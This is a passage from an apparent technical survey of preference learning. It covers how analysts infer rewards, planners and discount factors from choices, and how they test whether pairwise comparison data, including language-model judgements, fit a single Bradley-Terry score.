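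This may help to explain a result from Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), who ran such a sweep for their new method, QVIRL, in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated demonstrators in small grids with four values of $\beta$, ranging from random to optimal behaviour, and fitted each demonstrator's actions under all four values, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. They scored the fits by comparing the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learner gave to the best action in held-out data.

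With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a less reliable demonstrator than the real one. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that a slight underestimate of $\beta$ is safer than an overestimate. But they scored the learner on its predicted actions, so the experiment doesn't directly show which value of $\beta$ gives the most accurate reward.

### Splitting the data

The analyst can also fit the model separately to early and late data. Suppose the person picked A over B in 60 of the first 100 trials and 88 of the next 100. The inferred reward gap is 0.41 in the first half and 2.0 in the second, and the difference is more than four times its standard error. Pooling all 200 trials gives a gap of 1.05, which is too high for the first half and too low for the second.

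One likely cause is that the person was still learning. They may have discovered how good A is, or they may have known all along and become more careful. A third option, C, helps to tell these apart. Suppose the gap between A and B in the late data is 2 and the gap between B and C is 1. If the early gaps are 1 and 0.5, both gaps have doubled, as they would if the person's choices had only become less noisy. If the early gaps are 0.4 and 1, the person's estimate of A has probably changed.

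*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows, for two kinds of learner, that what an analyst can recover depends on how the person learns. The first is a no-regret learner, whose average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. The analyst can assume that this learner's latest action is the best one, and the total loss from doing so will be at most slightly larger than the learner's own. But no algorithm can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much better the best action is than the others. Intuitively, if a person has settled on thrillers and watches nothing else, the analyst can't tell whether they would find comedies nearly as good or dreadful.

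The second kind makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that converge on the true rewards. Here the analyst can choose the reward that reproduces how often each action has been taken so far. Early mistakes affect the result less as data accumulate, and the paper proves a bound on the error for each action, assuming that the analyst knows $\beta$ and the sum of the rewards. In a short record, early mistakes still have a noticeable effect, so it may be better to drop the early data.

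A difference between early and late data may also have nothing to do with learning. People's tastes may have changed, A itself may have improved, or, if the data come from many people, the mix of people may have changed. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to an election poll that interviews different voters each time. If a candidate's support rises by two points after a speech, perhaps 2% of voters switched to the candidate, or perhaps 6% did while 4% switched away. Only repeated observations of the same people can show which happened.

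Splitting the data by setting works in much the same way. If a driver's commutes and holiday trips lead to different inferred rewards, the model may have the wrong transition probabilities for one of them, the driver may be more tired on the commute, or the driver may enjoy scenery more on holiday. The two rewards may also be equivalent, because potential shaping can make equivalent rewards look very different. The analyst should therefore check whether the two rewards rank policies differently in the same environment before looking for a cause.

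### Simulating from the fitted model

An analyst can check a fitted model by generating behaviour from it and comparing that behaviour with the real data. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) used this check on a simulated driver. The driver crosses a grid of traffic cones, parked cars and ice patches, and the car may slip sideways on the ice. The driver plans using only the objects it attends to, and it tends to ignore ice.

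The researchers recorded 100 trips and fitted an IRL model that wrongly assumed full attention. They made the task easy by supplying the true rewards for reaching the goal and for hitting cones or parked cars, which left only extra rewards for driving on ice, a discount factor and two kinds of noise to fit. They then simulated 100 new trips from the best-fitting model.

The simulated trips were much noisier than the real ones, and some never reached the goal. The original driver crossed two ice patches between the cones about equally often, but the trips simulated from the fitted model crossed the first and largely avoided the second. An algorithm that assumes the driver saw the ice can explain crossing it only as noise or as a liking for ice, and neither reproduced this pattern.

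Banerjee and colleagues chose this scenario to show that such failures can happen, so the result doesn't show how common they are. Their reward function was also inflexible. A more flexible one could match how often the driver takes each action in each place, but it would probably still get whole trips wrong. The driver decides what to attend to at the start of a trip and sticks to it, so earlier actions help predict later ones. A standard IRL policy depends only on the current state, so it cannot reproduce that dependence.

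It matters which patterns the analyst checks, because the fitting procedure guarantees that some will match. Rawat and Rust explain that maximum causal entropy IRL adjusts the reward until the model's expected total of each feature equals the observed total. If distance is a feature, the simulated trips will have the same average length as the observed trips even if the model is badly wrong. The analyst learns more from patterns that the procedure was not fitted to match, such as the order of actions or how often someone turns back.

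One warning sign is that simulations from the fitted model do not match the observed behavior. Suppose Alice has nine days to write each of twenty papers and finishes every one on day nine. A crude noise model that gives her the same chance of doing the work each day fits best when that chance is one in nine. In simulations from this model, she leaves about seven of the twenty papers unfinished and finishes only about one on the last day. With a single paper, the mismatch would be easy to overlook.

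A missing pattern is not always a reason to change the model. An analyst who checks fifty patterns should expect a few mismatches by chance, and so needs to simulate many datasets of the same size from the fitted model and count how many lack the pattern. The fitting software may also have stopped before it found the best fit. Some patterns, such as which of two identical lanes a driver prefers, do not matter for the decision.

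### Accurate predictions from the wrong motive

A model can pass all these checks and still have the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans argue that very different assumed motives may lead to almost the same predictions, especially when the goal is far away. In their example of 99 boring days before an important goal, a model in which the person enjoys boring tasks makes only one wrong prediction, so a model with the correct goal has to be almost flawless to beat it.

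The log score is finer than accuracy, but it can still favor a model with the wrong goal. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to what happened. Suppose the enjoyment model gives the boring task a probability of 99% on each of 100 days, and the person does the task every day except the last. The model's total is −5.6. A model with the correct goal that gives the right action a probability of 94% each day scores lower, at −6.2. It would need a probability of about 95% to score higher.

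One objection is that real data are richer than this. People study differently for an exam than for pleasure, so a model that represents the goal should predict those details better. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but point to a precedent from language modelling. Researchers expected tree-based models to predict text well because linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, but simpler models that treated text as a linear sequence got better log scores.

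Often the data lack the details needed to infer what a person wants. A log of someone's online activity may contain months of course notes but not the exam or the job it led to. In other cases, the same action fits several motives. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. An algorithm that assumes people have full information and make no slips can only infer that the person wants the side effects.

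Even deciding what counts as an action can assume a conclusion about a person's values. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, it may be unclear whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values, but an algorithm that labels actions in video has to treat it as if it does or as if it doesn't. If the analyst wrongly thinks that someone could have taken an action, the algorithm may infer that the person strongly prefers not to take it.

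Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward. For the person with the boring task, one such prediction might be what they would do if someone canceled the goal on day 50, an event that does not occur in a record of 99 ordinary days.

### Three explanations of a cup of tea

Even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour would not be enough to infer their preferences without assumptions about how they plan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ explains the person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

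Suppose a person always chooses tea over coffee. At least three pairs explain this:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What would serve the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Picks tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

All three predict the person's choices perfectly. Any reward function can be made to fit any policy in this way, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever a program does on the person's behalf, its actions are at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

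Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations would not rule out the second and third explanations, even though they seem contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that explains the policy must contain enough information to generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs in the table are close to that minimum. A realistic account of a person, which describes their wants and biases separately, must also contain information about which actions were mistakes, so it is likely to be more complex.

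The realistic account also has a mirror image. For any planner $p$, define a planner $-p$ that treats each reward function as $p$ would treat its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

so the opposite reward function explains the behaviour equally well, and describing it takes only two extra minus signs. A procrastinating Alice who wants to finish her paper has a mirror image who wants to leave it unfinished and plans against her own wishes.

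Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is semi-formal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a strange enough language the realistic account would be the shortest. They rely on a "reasonable" language, but nobody has defined precisely what makes a language reasonable.

The mirror image also appears in ordinary comparison data. The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the product $\beta(r_A - r_B)$, which stays the same if both $\beta$ and the rewards change sign. A sweep that included negative values of $\beta$ would therefore find an equally good fit with every inferred preference reversed. Analysts exclude those values because they assume that people tend to choose what they want, but they cannot check that assumption using the comparison data.

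### Any discount factor can fit

Economists proved a related result for people who plan well. Suppose a traveller decides whether to buy a railcard, which brings savings worth 5 in the next period. The traveller buys it 88% of the time, so with $\beta = 1$ the log-odds are 2. If $u$ is the immediate reward of buying the card, then

$$2 = u + 5\gamma$$

If the discount factor is 0.9, $u$ is −2.5, and the traveller dislikes paying for the card but looks ahead to the savings. If it is 0, $u$ is 2, and the traveller ignores the future and enjoys buying railcards. If the railway abolishes the savings, the first model predicts that the traveller will buy the card in 8% of such decisions, and the second predicts 88%.

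The general version takes only a few lines under the maximum causal entropy model with $\alpha = 1$. Let the reward for each action be the logarithm of its observed probability:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

If the reward for each action is the log of its choice probability, every state has a soft value of zero. When future states are worth zero, a state's soft value is the log of the sum of its action probabilities, which is $\log 1 = 0$. The discount factor then multiplies zero, so the model reproduces the behaviour exactly for any discount factor and any transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust use this reward as an example of a perfect fit that is wrong, because the value of an action's consequences is counted as part of the immediate reward for taking it.

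Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, trace the general result to Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002). For every discount factor of at least 0 and below 1, some set of rewards fits the choices perfectly. Researchers therefore usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95, or assume a particular formula for the rewards. The result also means that, without further restrictions, no data on states and choices could contradict the model. A good fit is then no evidence for the model, and the clustered errors from the junction example could never appear.

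Some predictions do not depend on how this ambiguity is resolved. If the railway cuts the card's price, and the analyst knows that the cut is worth 1 unit to the traveller, the log-odds rise from 2 to 3 whatever the discount factor. Rawat and Rust cite proofs that whole classes of such predictions hold even when the reward is not identified.

### Assumptions that rule explanations out

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst has to add normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the person's reward or planner that observation alone cannot supply. They are encouraged that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions. For example, most people would say that someone who keeps resetting passwords has a bad memory, rather than that they enjoy resetting passwords.

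Stating how good each demonstrator is can make such a judgement explicit. The method of Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues uses a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. The algorithm discards every reward function under which some demonstrator would exceed their limit. It needs no formula for how people make mistakes, and adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of surviving rewards. A strict enough limit rules out the explanation that the tea drinker picks the worst option, but not the explanation that they are indifferent, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are equal. The method needs extra steps to remove such rewards. If a declared limit is too strict, the algorithm may also discard the true reward.

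Economists often assume instead that they know the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialized fiction in which readers could always stop reading, and the researchers set the reward for stopping to zero. When the discount factor and transition probabilities are also known, this assumption is enough to recover all the other rewards. If the assumed reward is wrong, the other rewards will be wrong too, but the fit will still be perfect.

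Observing the person in several environments removes some of the ambiguity. If the traveller stops buying railcards when they no longer save money, the analyst can reject the hypothesis that the traveller enjoys buying them. There are proofs that two sufficiently different environments can be enough, but they assume a known decision rule. Observing more environments cannot rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image, because $(-p)(-R)$ and $p(R)$ are the same policy in all of them.

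The discount factor calls for a third approach, an exclusion restriction. The analyst looks for something that changes a choice's future consequences but not its immediate reward. Suppose a second traveller has the same immediate reward for buying the card but would save only 3, and buys it 55% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.2. Subtracting one traveller's equation from the other's gives

$$2 - 0.2 = \gamma(5 - 3)$$

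so the discount factor is 0.9 and the immediate reward is −2.5. Abbring and Daljord list real studies with the same logic. One used the expected resale price of textbooks, and another used the expected quality of future games for a console.

The value of the future usually depends on the discount factor, unlike the savings in this example, so the equation is not linear and may have several solutions. Abbring and Daljord prove that, under mild conditions, one exclusion restriction narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, apart from values very close to 1. In some special cases, such as deciding when to stop or when to replace a machine, it leaves only one value. Further restrictions can eliminate the false solutions. Someone like Alice, who gives extra weight to the present, has two unknown discount factors. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice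 Models* (2025) shows that the analyst then needs at least two restrictions.

Exclusion restrictions also make it possible for the model not to fit the data. If the second traveller bought the card more often than the first despite the smaller savings, no discount factor between 0 and 1 would fit. The analyst would then know that the model or the restriction was wrong, but not which.

The restriction is still an assumption about what people want. A textbook with a high resale price may also be a newer edition that is more useful today, so the price may not affect only the future. According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), applied studies that use exclusion restrictions usually add other assumptions, such as a formula for the payoffs. The method also relies on knowing the distribution of the noise in people's choices. Abbring and Daljord cite a proof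 by Norets and Tang that every discount factor becomes possible again if we keep only the weakest assumptions about this noise, even with a formula for the payoffs.

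## Testing whether comparison data fit a single score

An analyst can test the Bradley-Terry model on pairwise choices without any exclusion restriction, because the model has far fewer free parameters than there are pairs. Fifty options make 1,225 pairs, each with its own choice frequency, but the model has only 49 independent score differences to fit them. With data on enough of the pairs, the analyst can fit the model to some of the frequencies and check how well it predicts the others.

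### What a single score requires

Suppose a person compares A, B and C, with 100 trials for each pair. They pick A over B 65 times, B over C 62 times and A over C 55 times. In the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds add up along a chain, because the score gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps:

$$\log\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}} = \log\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} + \log\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}$$

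Here $p_{AC}$ is the probability of picking A over C. The log-odds are 0.62 for A over B and 0.49 for B over C. If a single score fit the data, the log-odds for A over C would be their sum, 1.11, and the person would pick A over C about 75 times in 100. The person picked A 55 times, which gives log-odds of only 0.20. The difference between 1.11 and 0.20 is about 2.5 times its standard error, and sampling error alone would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time.

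A model fitted to all three pairs at once spreads the error evenly and predicts 58, 55 and 62 wins. It makes A against C the most lopsided pair, although that pair is the closest in the data.

Additivity of log-odds depends on the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry formula, but a weaker condition holds for other curves too. Under strong stochastic transitivity, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then

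$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC})$$

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), treats strong transitivity as a crucial property of models in which the chance of winning rises with the difference in scores. The Thurstone model, one of these, uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. It predicts 76 wins for A over C rather than 75, so changing the curve would not fix the poor fit. The person's choices fall short of strong transitivity by 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10.

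Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time, which it does here. The Bradley-Terry model implies strong transitivity, which in turn implies weak transitivity. The shortfall of 0.10 is about 1.5 standard errors, so these 300 choices count against the Bradley-Terry model but do not settle whether the person's underlying probabilities satisfy strong transitivity.

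A failure of additivity can be fairly harmless. For example, someone might value A two units above B and B two units above C, but pick at random 20% of the time because they don't read the question. They would choose A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% and A over C 89%. The Bradley-Terry model predicts 94% for A over C from the first two figures. Its ranking is still correct, although the sizes of the gaps are wrong. It is a worse problem if a person mostly picks A over B, B over C and C over A, because no ranking agrees with all three majorities.

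### Testing in favour of transitivity

Most tests of transitivity assume it and check whether the data contradict it. No such test could reject weak transitivity in the example, because the observed frequencies satisfy it. But failing to reject it isn't evidence that the person's preferences are transitive. If they really preferred C to A 52% of the time, which would make their preferences a cycle, there would still be about a 10% chance of their picking A in at least 55 of 100 trials. With only a handful of trials per pair, the test would hardly ever detect a cycle.

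Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the burden of proof. The starting hypothesis is that weak transitivity fails, and the analyst accepts transitivity only if the data reject that. The statistic compares how well the data fit with no restrictions and how well they fit if the probabilities have to form a cycle. For three options that the data put in the order A, B, C, it reduces to

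$$T = 2n \min\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p_{AC}\,\Vert\,\tfrac12),\;\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p_{AB}\,\Vert\,\tfrac12) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p_{BC}\,\Vert\,\tfrac12)\Big)$$

where $n$ is the number of trials per pair, the hats mark observed frequencies, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,\tfrac12) = p\log 2p + (1-p)\log 2(1-p)$ measures how far a frequency is from a fair coin. The formula has two parts because there are two ways to turn this order into a cycle. One is to reverse the result for A and C, and the other is to reverse both of the other results. The statistic measures whichever is easier to reconcile with the data.

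In the example, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(0.55\,\Vert\,\tfrac12)$ is 0.0050, and multiplying by 200 gives 1.0. Reversing the other two results would give 15.0, so $T$ is the smaller value, 1.0. This is below the critical value of 4.23 at the 5% level (2.95 at 10% and 7.29 at 1%), so the data don't establish transitivity. If A had beaten C 70 times, the two values would be 16.5 and 15.0, and $T$ would be 15.0, which is well above the critical value even at the 1% level and would establish transitivity.

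With A beating B 65 times and B beating C 62 times, the conditions and the test come out as follows for three possible results between A and C:

| A's wins over C | Weak transitivity in the data | Strong transitivity in the data | Distance from the Bradley-Terry prediction | Toyoda's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Fails | Fails by 0.20 | 3.7 standard errors | 0 |
| 55 | Holds | Fails by 0.10 | 2.5 standard errors | 1.0 |
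| 70 | Holds | Holds | 0.7 standard errors | 15.0 |

A would need to beat C in 61 of 100 trials to pass at the 5% level. The same 55% would be enough with a little over 420 trials per pair.

With more than three options, the statistic is the smallest value over all sets of three. Fifty options contain 19,600 such sets, and one set with close results can prevent a pass. But Toyoda proves that, for any number of options, the rate of false passes approaches the chosen level as the number of trials per pair increases. In simulations with up to 15 options, the rate stayed close to 5% even in the worst case.

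The test requires every pair to be compared the same number of times, which rules out most of the datasets used to train reward models. Passing the test supports only the existence of a ranking. It does not show whether the Bradley-Terry scores are spaced correctly, so an analyst who wants to weigh a large gain on one option against two small gains on others needs a test of the whole model.

### Testing the whole model

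How small a misfit can a test detect? Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, measure misfit by the typical difference between the true choice probabilities and those of the closest Bradley-Terry model. They prove that with $n$ options and $k$ comparisons of every pair, the smallest misfit that any test can reliably detect is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nk}}$$

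and they give a test that achieves this. Doubling the comparisons per pair lets the analyst detect a misfit about 30% smaller. Doubling the number of options does the same, but takes roughly four times as many comparisons in total, so it is cheaper to ask about the same pairs again.

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, extend the approach to other curves, including the normal one. Their method fits the scores to half of the comparisons and checks them on the other half. If an option wins $Z$ of the $k$ held-out comparisons for some pair, and the fitted model gives it a probability of $\hat p$, the pair contributes

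$$\frac{Z(Z-1)}{k(k-1)} - 2\hat p\,\frac{Z}{k} + \hat p^2$$

For each pair of options, the test estimates the squared difference between the true probability and the model's prediction, corrected for sampling error. Suppose the model predicts that A beats C 62% of the time, and A wins 27 of 50 held-out trials. The squared difference is $0.08^2 = 0.0064$, but sampling error is expected to contribute about 0.0051 of that, so the pair adds only 0.0013 to the test statistic, which is the sum over all pairs. To decide how large a sum counts as evidence against a single score, Makur and Singh simulate many datasets from models that have a single score per option and use the 95th percentile of the resulting sums as the threshold.

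They applied the test to votes from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, in which language models compete in pairs and voters judge their responses to the same prompt. The result depends on how the votes fall into two halves, so they repeated the split many times. With only a few of the most frequently compared models, about 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold. With 21 models, about 60% did. The splits reuse the same votes, so they are not independent tests, but the fit clearly gets worse as more models are added.

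Part of that misfit could come from the order of the responses rather than from the models. Makur and Singh treat "model 1 shown first" and "model 2 shown first" as separate comparisons, but a single score per model has to give model 1 the same probability of winning in both. If voters tend to favour whichever response comes first, the test will count that as misfit.

An order effect of this kind can also distort the scores. Yan (2025) simulated such an effect in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*. Every pair met once, and the same member of the pair always had the advantage, like a team that always plays at home. The scores from the ordinary Bradley-Terry model became less accurate as the advantage grew, and adding more competitors did not reduce the error. A model with one extra parameter for the advantage was hardly affected. So before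 concluding that someone's preferences don't fit a single score, it makes sense to add such a parameter and test again.

### Seven language models and four tasks

The tests so far all assume a particular curve. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether the choices of language models fit a single score under any increasing curve. They had seven openly available models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, choose between every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more inhabitants, and which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

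For every three items, ordered by average win rate, the researchers calculate the shortfall from strong transitivity, which was 0.10 in the example of A, B and C. They count it as zero when the three items satisfy strong transitivity, and then average over all sets of three. Some shortfall will arise by chance, so they fit an increasing curve that predicts each pair's choice frequency from the difference between the two items' average win rates. They then simulate 1,000 datasets from this curve and count how many have an average shortfall at least as large as the real one.

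With all the data pooled, the test rejected a single score for nearly every combination of model and task. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. It rejected a single score in all of them, for every model and task, but the size of the effect varied widely. The median excess over chance was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas but only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

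These controls are good but imperfect, because holding the order fixed doesn't remove a preference for the first item. Suppose A, B and C have true scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, the first item listed gets a bonus of 1, and the prompts always list A before B, B before C and A before C. The model then favours A over B by 0.4, B over C by 0.4 and C over A by 0.2. These preferences form a cycle even though each item has a single score. Averaging over both orders removes a constant bonus like this one. The pooled data do this, but they also mix four wordings.

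The labels are a bigger worry. The models answered by naming the letter randomly assigned to an item. As written, Chawla and colleagues' algorithm draws two letters for each pair and keeps them for every wording and both orders. If a model tends to choose some letters over others, this would bias different pairs in different directions, which could look like intransitivity. The researchers did not repeat the test with the letters held fixed, but they say that someone concerned about labels could do so.

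### Several rankings in place of one

Chawla and colleagues propose that the models choose as if they switched between several rankings. Each ranking can be consistent even though the mixture isn't. Suppose someone uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the choices form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. If the person also flips a coin in 40% of trials, each of these figures drops to 60%.

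Their statistical model gives each ranking $k$ its own scores $\theta_k$, a share $\pi_k$ of the choices and a rate $\alpha_k$ of coin flips:

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk}))}\right]$$

The researchers allowed up to five rankings and tested the model by hiding all comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time. In most cases it predicted the hidden choices at least as well as a single set of scores did, with the largest gains on half-lives and the car dilemmas.

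Some of the rankings make sense. In data from human participants on the car dilemmas, one ranking accounted for 59% of the choices and favored children and pregnant women. Another accounted for 26% and favored doctors and executives over them. A reward function fitted to the pooled answers would describe neither group. But on city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks more like confusion about one city than a difference in values.

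The explanation doesn't cover all the cases, though. In eight of the 28 combinations of language model and task, the fitted mixture had effectively only one ranking, yet the transitivity test still rejected a single score. The most striking case is OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, where the median excess shortfall of 0.077 was among the largest in the study. A mixture with one ranking can produce a shortfall only by chance, so something else must be responsible there, perhaps the letters or a tendency to compare different pairs on different features.

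At the other extreme, some estimates were almost five rankings, the most the researchers allowed. In their checks on simulated data, the method became less reliable with five. They also acknowledge that they cannot tell a mixture of rankings from noise that is correlated between comparisons. The evidence that these models' choices don't fit a single score is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular number of rankings.

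### What a misfitted model learns

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model returns a set of scores whether or not the choices came from scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what those scores are. With unlimited data, the standard fitting procedure picks the scores $r$ that minimize

$$\sum_{\text{pairs } i,j} w_{ij}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p_{ij}\,\Big\Vert\,\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_i-r_j))}\Big)$$

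where $w_{ij}$ is the share of all comparisons that involve this pair. The result is the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, but closeness counts most for the pairs that people compared most often. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the weights make no difference in the long run, as long as the comparisons link all the options. If it's wrong, they decide what the analyst concludes.

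Suppose nobody had compared A with C in the 60% cycle. The log-odds of A over B and of B over C are both 0.41, so the fitted model adds them and predicts that A beats C 69% of the time. The true rate is 40%. The analyst would see no sign of a problem, because the model fits both observed pairs perfectly.

Now suppose the analyst does collect some comparisons of A and C. The conclusion depends on how many:

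| Comparisons of A and C, relative to each other pair | Predicted chance that A beats C | Inferred ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | A, B, C |
| Half as many | 55% | A, B, C |
| Equally many | 50% | All tied |
| Twice as many | 46% | C, B, A |

Every row describes the same person, who chooses A over C 40% of the time. Whoever chooses which pairs people see can therefore reverse the inferred ranking without changing any preferences.

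More comparisons of the same pairs will not make a wrong model fit. Pukdee and colleagues showed this with two sets of simulated preferences over 16 items. The first set fits the Bradley-Terry model, and the second doesn't, though its closest Bradley-Terry fit is the same. They trained a small neural network on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons, and the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. As comparisons were added, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model was right, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it was wrong.

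No goodness-of-fit test can find the problem with the missing pair either. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, separate any set of average preferences into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that they cannot. In the example with 65, 62 and 55 wins, the cyclic part of the log-odds is 0.30 for each pair, running from A to B to C and back to A. A test can detect this part only if the comparisons form a closed loop. The number of independent checks in a dataset is the number of different pairs compared, minus the number of options, plus one, so three pairs among three options allow one check and two pairs allow none. Singh and Davidov prove that their test statistic is always zero when the compared pairs form a tree, meaning that they link all the options without closing a loop.

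It is therefore worth choosing some comparisons so that they form loops. An analyst with a budget for 10,000 comparisons among 50 options would do better to compare all three pairs in many sets of three than to spread the comparisons thinly over chains of options. Datasets for training reward models tend to fall far short of this, because each prompt has its own set of responses, often just two. With two responses per prompt, there are no loops within a prompt, and the data can contradict the model only if we assume that similar responses have similar scores.

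For such datasets, Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking how the pairs were produced. They prove that the Bradley-Terry model can represent the preferences if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently from two separate sources. This condition fails when someone makes the preferred response by editing the rejected one. Such a failure is grounds for suspecting a poor fit but doesn't prove one, because dependent pairs can still fit the model.

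They also propose a measure of coverage called connectivity. It is low when two different reward functions can agree on nearly all the pairs in the training data and still disagree on the responses the analyst cares about. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and evaluated them on the same general-purpose test set. The model trained on SHP picked the better response 78% of the time, against 74% for the one trained on HH-RLHF, although the HH-RLHF model separated the responses by wider margins. SHP's connectivity was more than four times that of HH-RLHF. Training on data from the same source as the test set gave 82%.

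With four datasets, this is suggestive at best. The test labels also came from a separate reward model, which gives each response one score, so they could not contain cycles. High connectivity does not prevent misfit. The comparisons of A with B and B with C connect all three options, but the prediction for A and C is still 29 points off.

### Scores that don't need the model to be true

One way around the problem is to define the target without a model. An option's Borda score is its average chance of beating each of the others, counting every opponent equally. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate such scores, with valid confidence intervals, using any machine-learning method to predict the individual choices. In the 60% cycle, each option has a Borda score of 50% no matter how often people compared each pair, provided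 they compared every pair sometimes.

When every pair is compared equally often, the usual Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their total wins, as the Borda ranking does. The two rankings can differ when some pairs are compared more often than others or when the analyst computes the scores in another way. For a method based on Markov chains, Makur and Singh prove that with $n$ options, a misfit proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ can be enough to make the rankings disagree. The smallest misfit their test can detect is smaller than this by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of comparisons per pair, so an analyst with enough comparisons per pair should get some warning.

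The Borda score is also an imperfect measure of what someone wants, because it depends on which other options are included. An option can rise in the ranking because the analyst adds several weak options that it beats especially often. An analyst who needs a reward function for new situations still has to assume something about how that function relates to the Borda score.

### Choices from larger menus

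The Boltzmann formula also covers choices among more than two options, and economists call it the multinomial logit model. It implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the chances of choosing two options stays the same whatever other options are available. In the standard counterexample, a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The formula keeps the car and the red bus equally likely, so it predicts that each of the three options gets a third of the trips. A commuter who doesn't care about colour would still drive half the time and split the rest between the buses.

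Hausman and McFadden (1984), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, introduced a test that needs only one survey. The analyst estimates from everyone's choices how much travellers mind cost and journey time, then removes one option, along with everybody who chose it, and estimates the same quantities again. If independence holds, the two sets of estimates should agree apart from sampling error. The test adds up the squared differences, weighted by how precisely the data determine them. It needs measured features such as cost, because in a model with only one score per option the two sets of estimates agree automatically. Hausman and McFadden also proposed comparing the logit model with a more general one, nested logit, in which similar options such as the two buses compete more closely with each other than with the car.

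Both tests look for particular kinds of failure, and the outcome can depend on which option the analyst removes or which ones they group together. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) proves that a test for every possible failure needs a number of observed choices that grows exponentially with the number of options. This is because the pattern could break in any menu of two or more options, and there are 1,013 such menus with ten options and over a million with 20.

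The requirement is much milder if the analyst tests only pairs, growing roughly in proportion to the number of options. But a model that passes a test on pairs can still fail on larger menus. The commuter picks the car over the red bus half the time, picks the car over the blue bus half the time, and has no preference between the buses. Equal scores for all three options fit those comparisons perfectly, but when all three are available, they wrongly predict that the commuter will drive on a third of days instead of half.

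## Comparing decision models on human data

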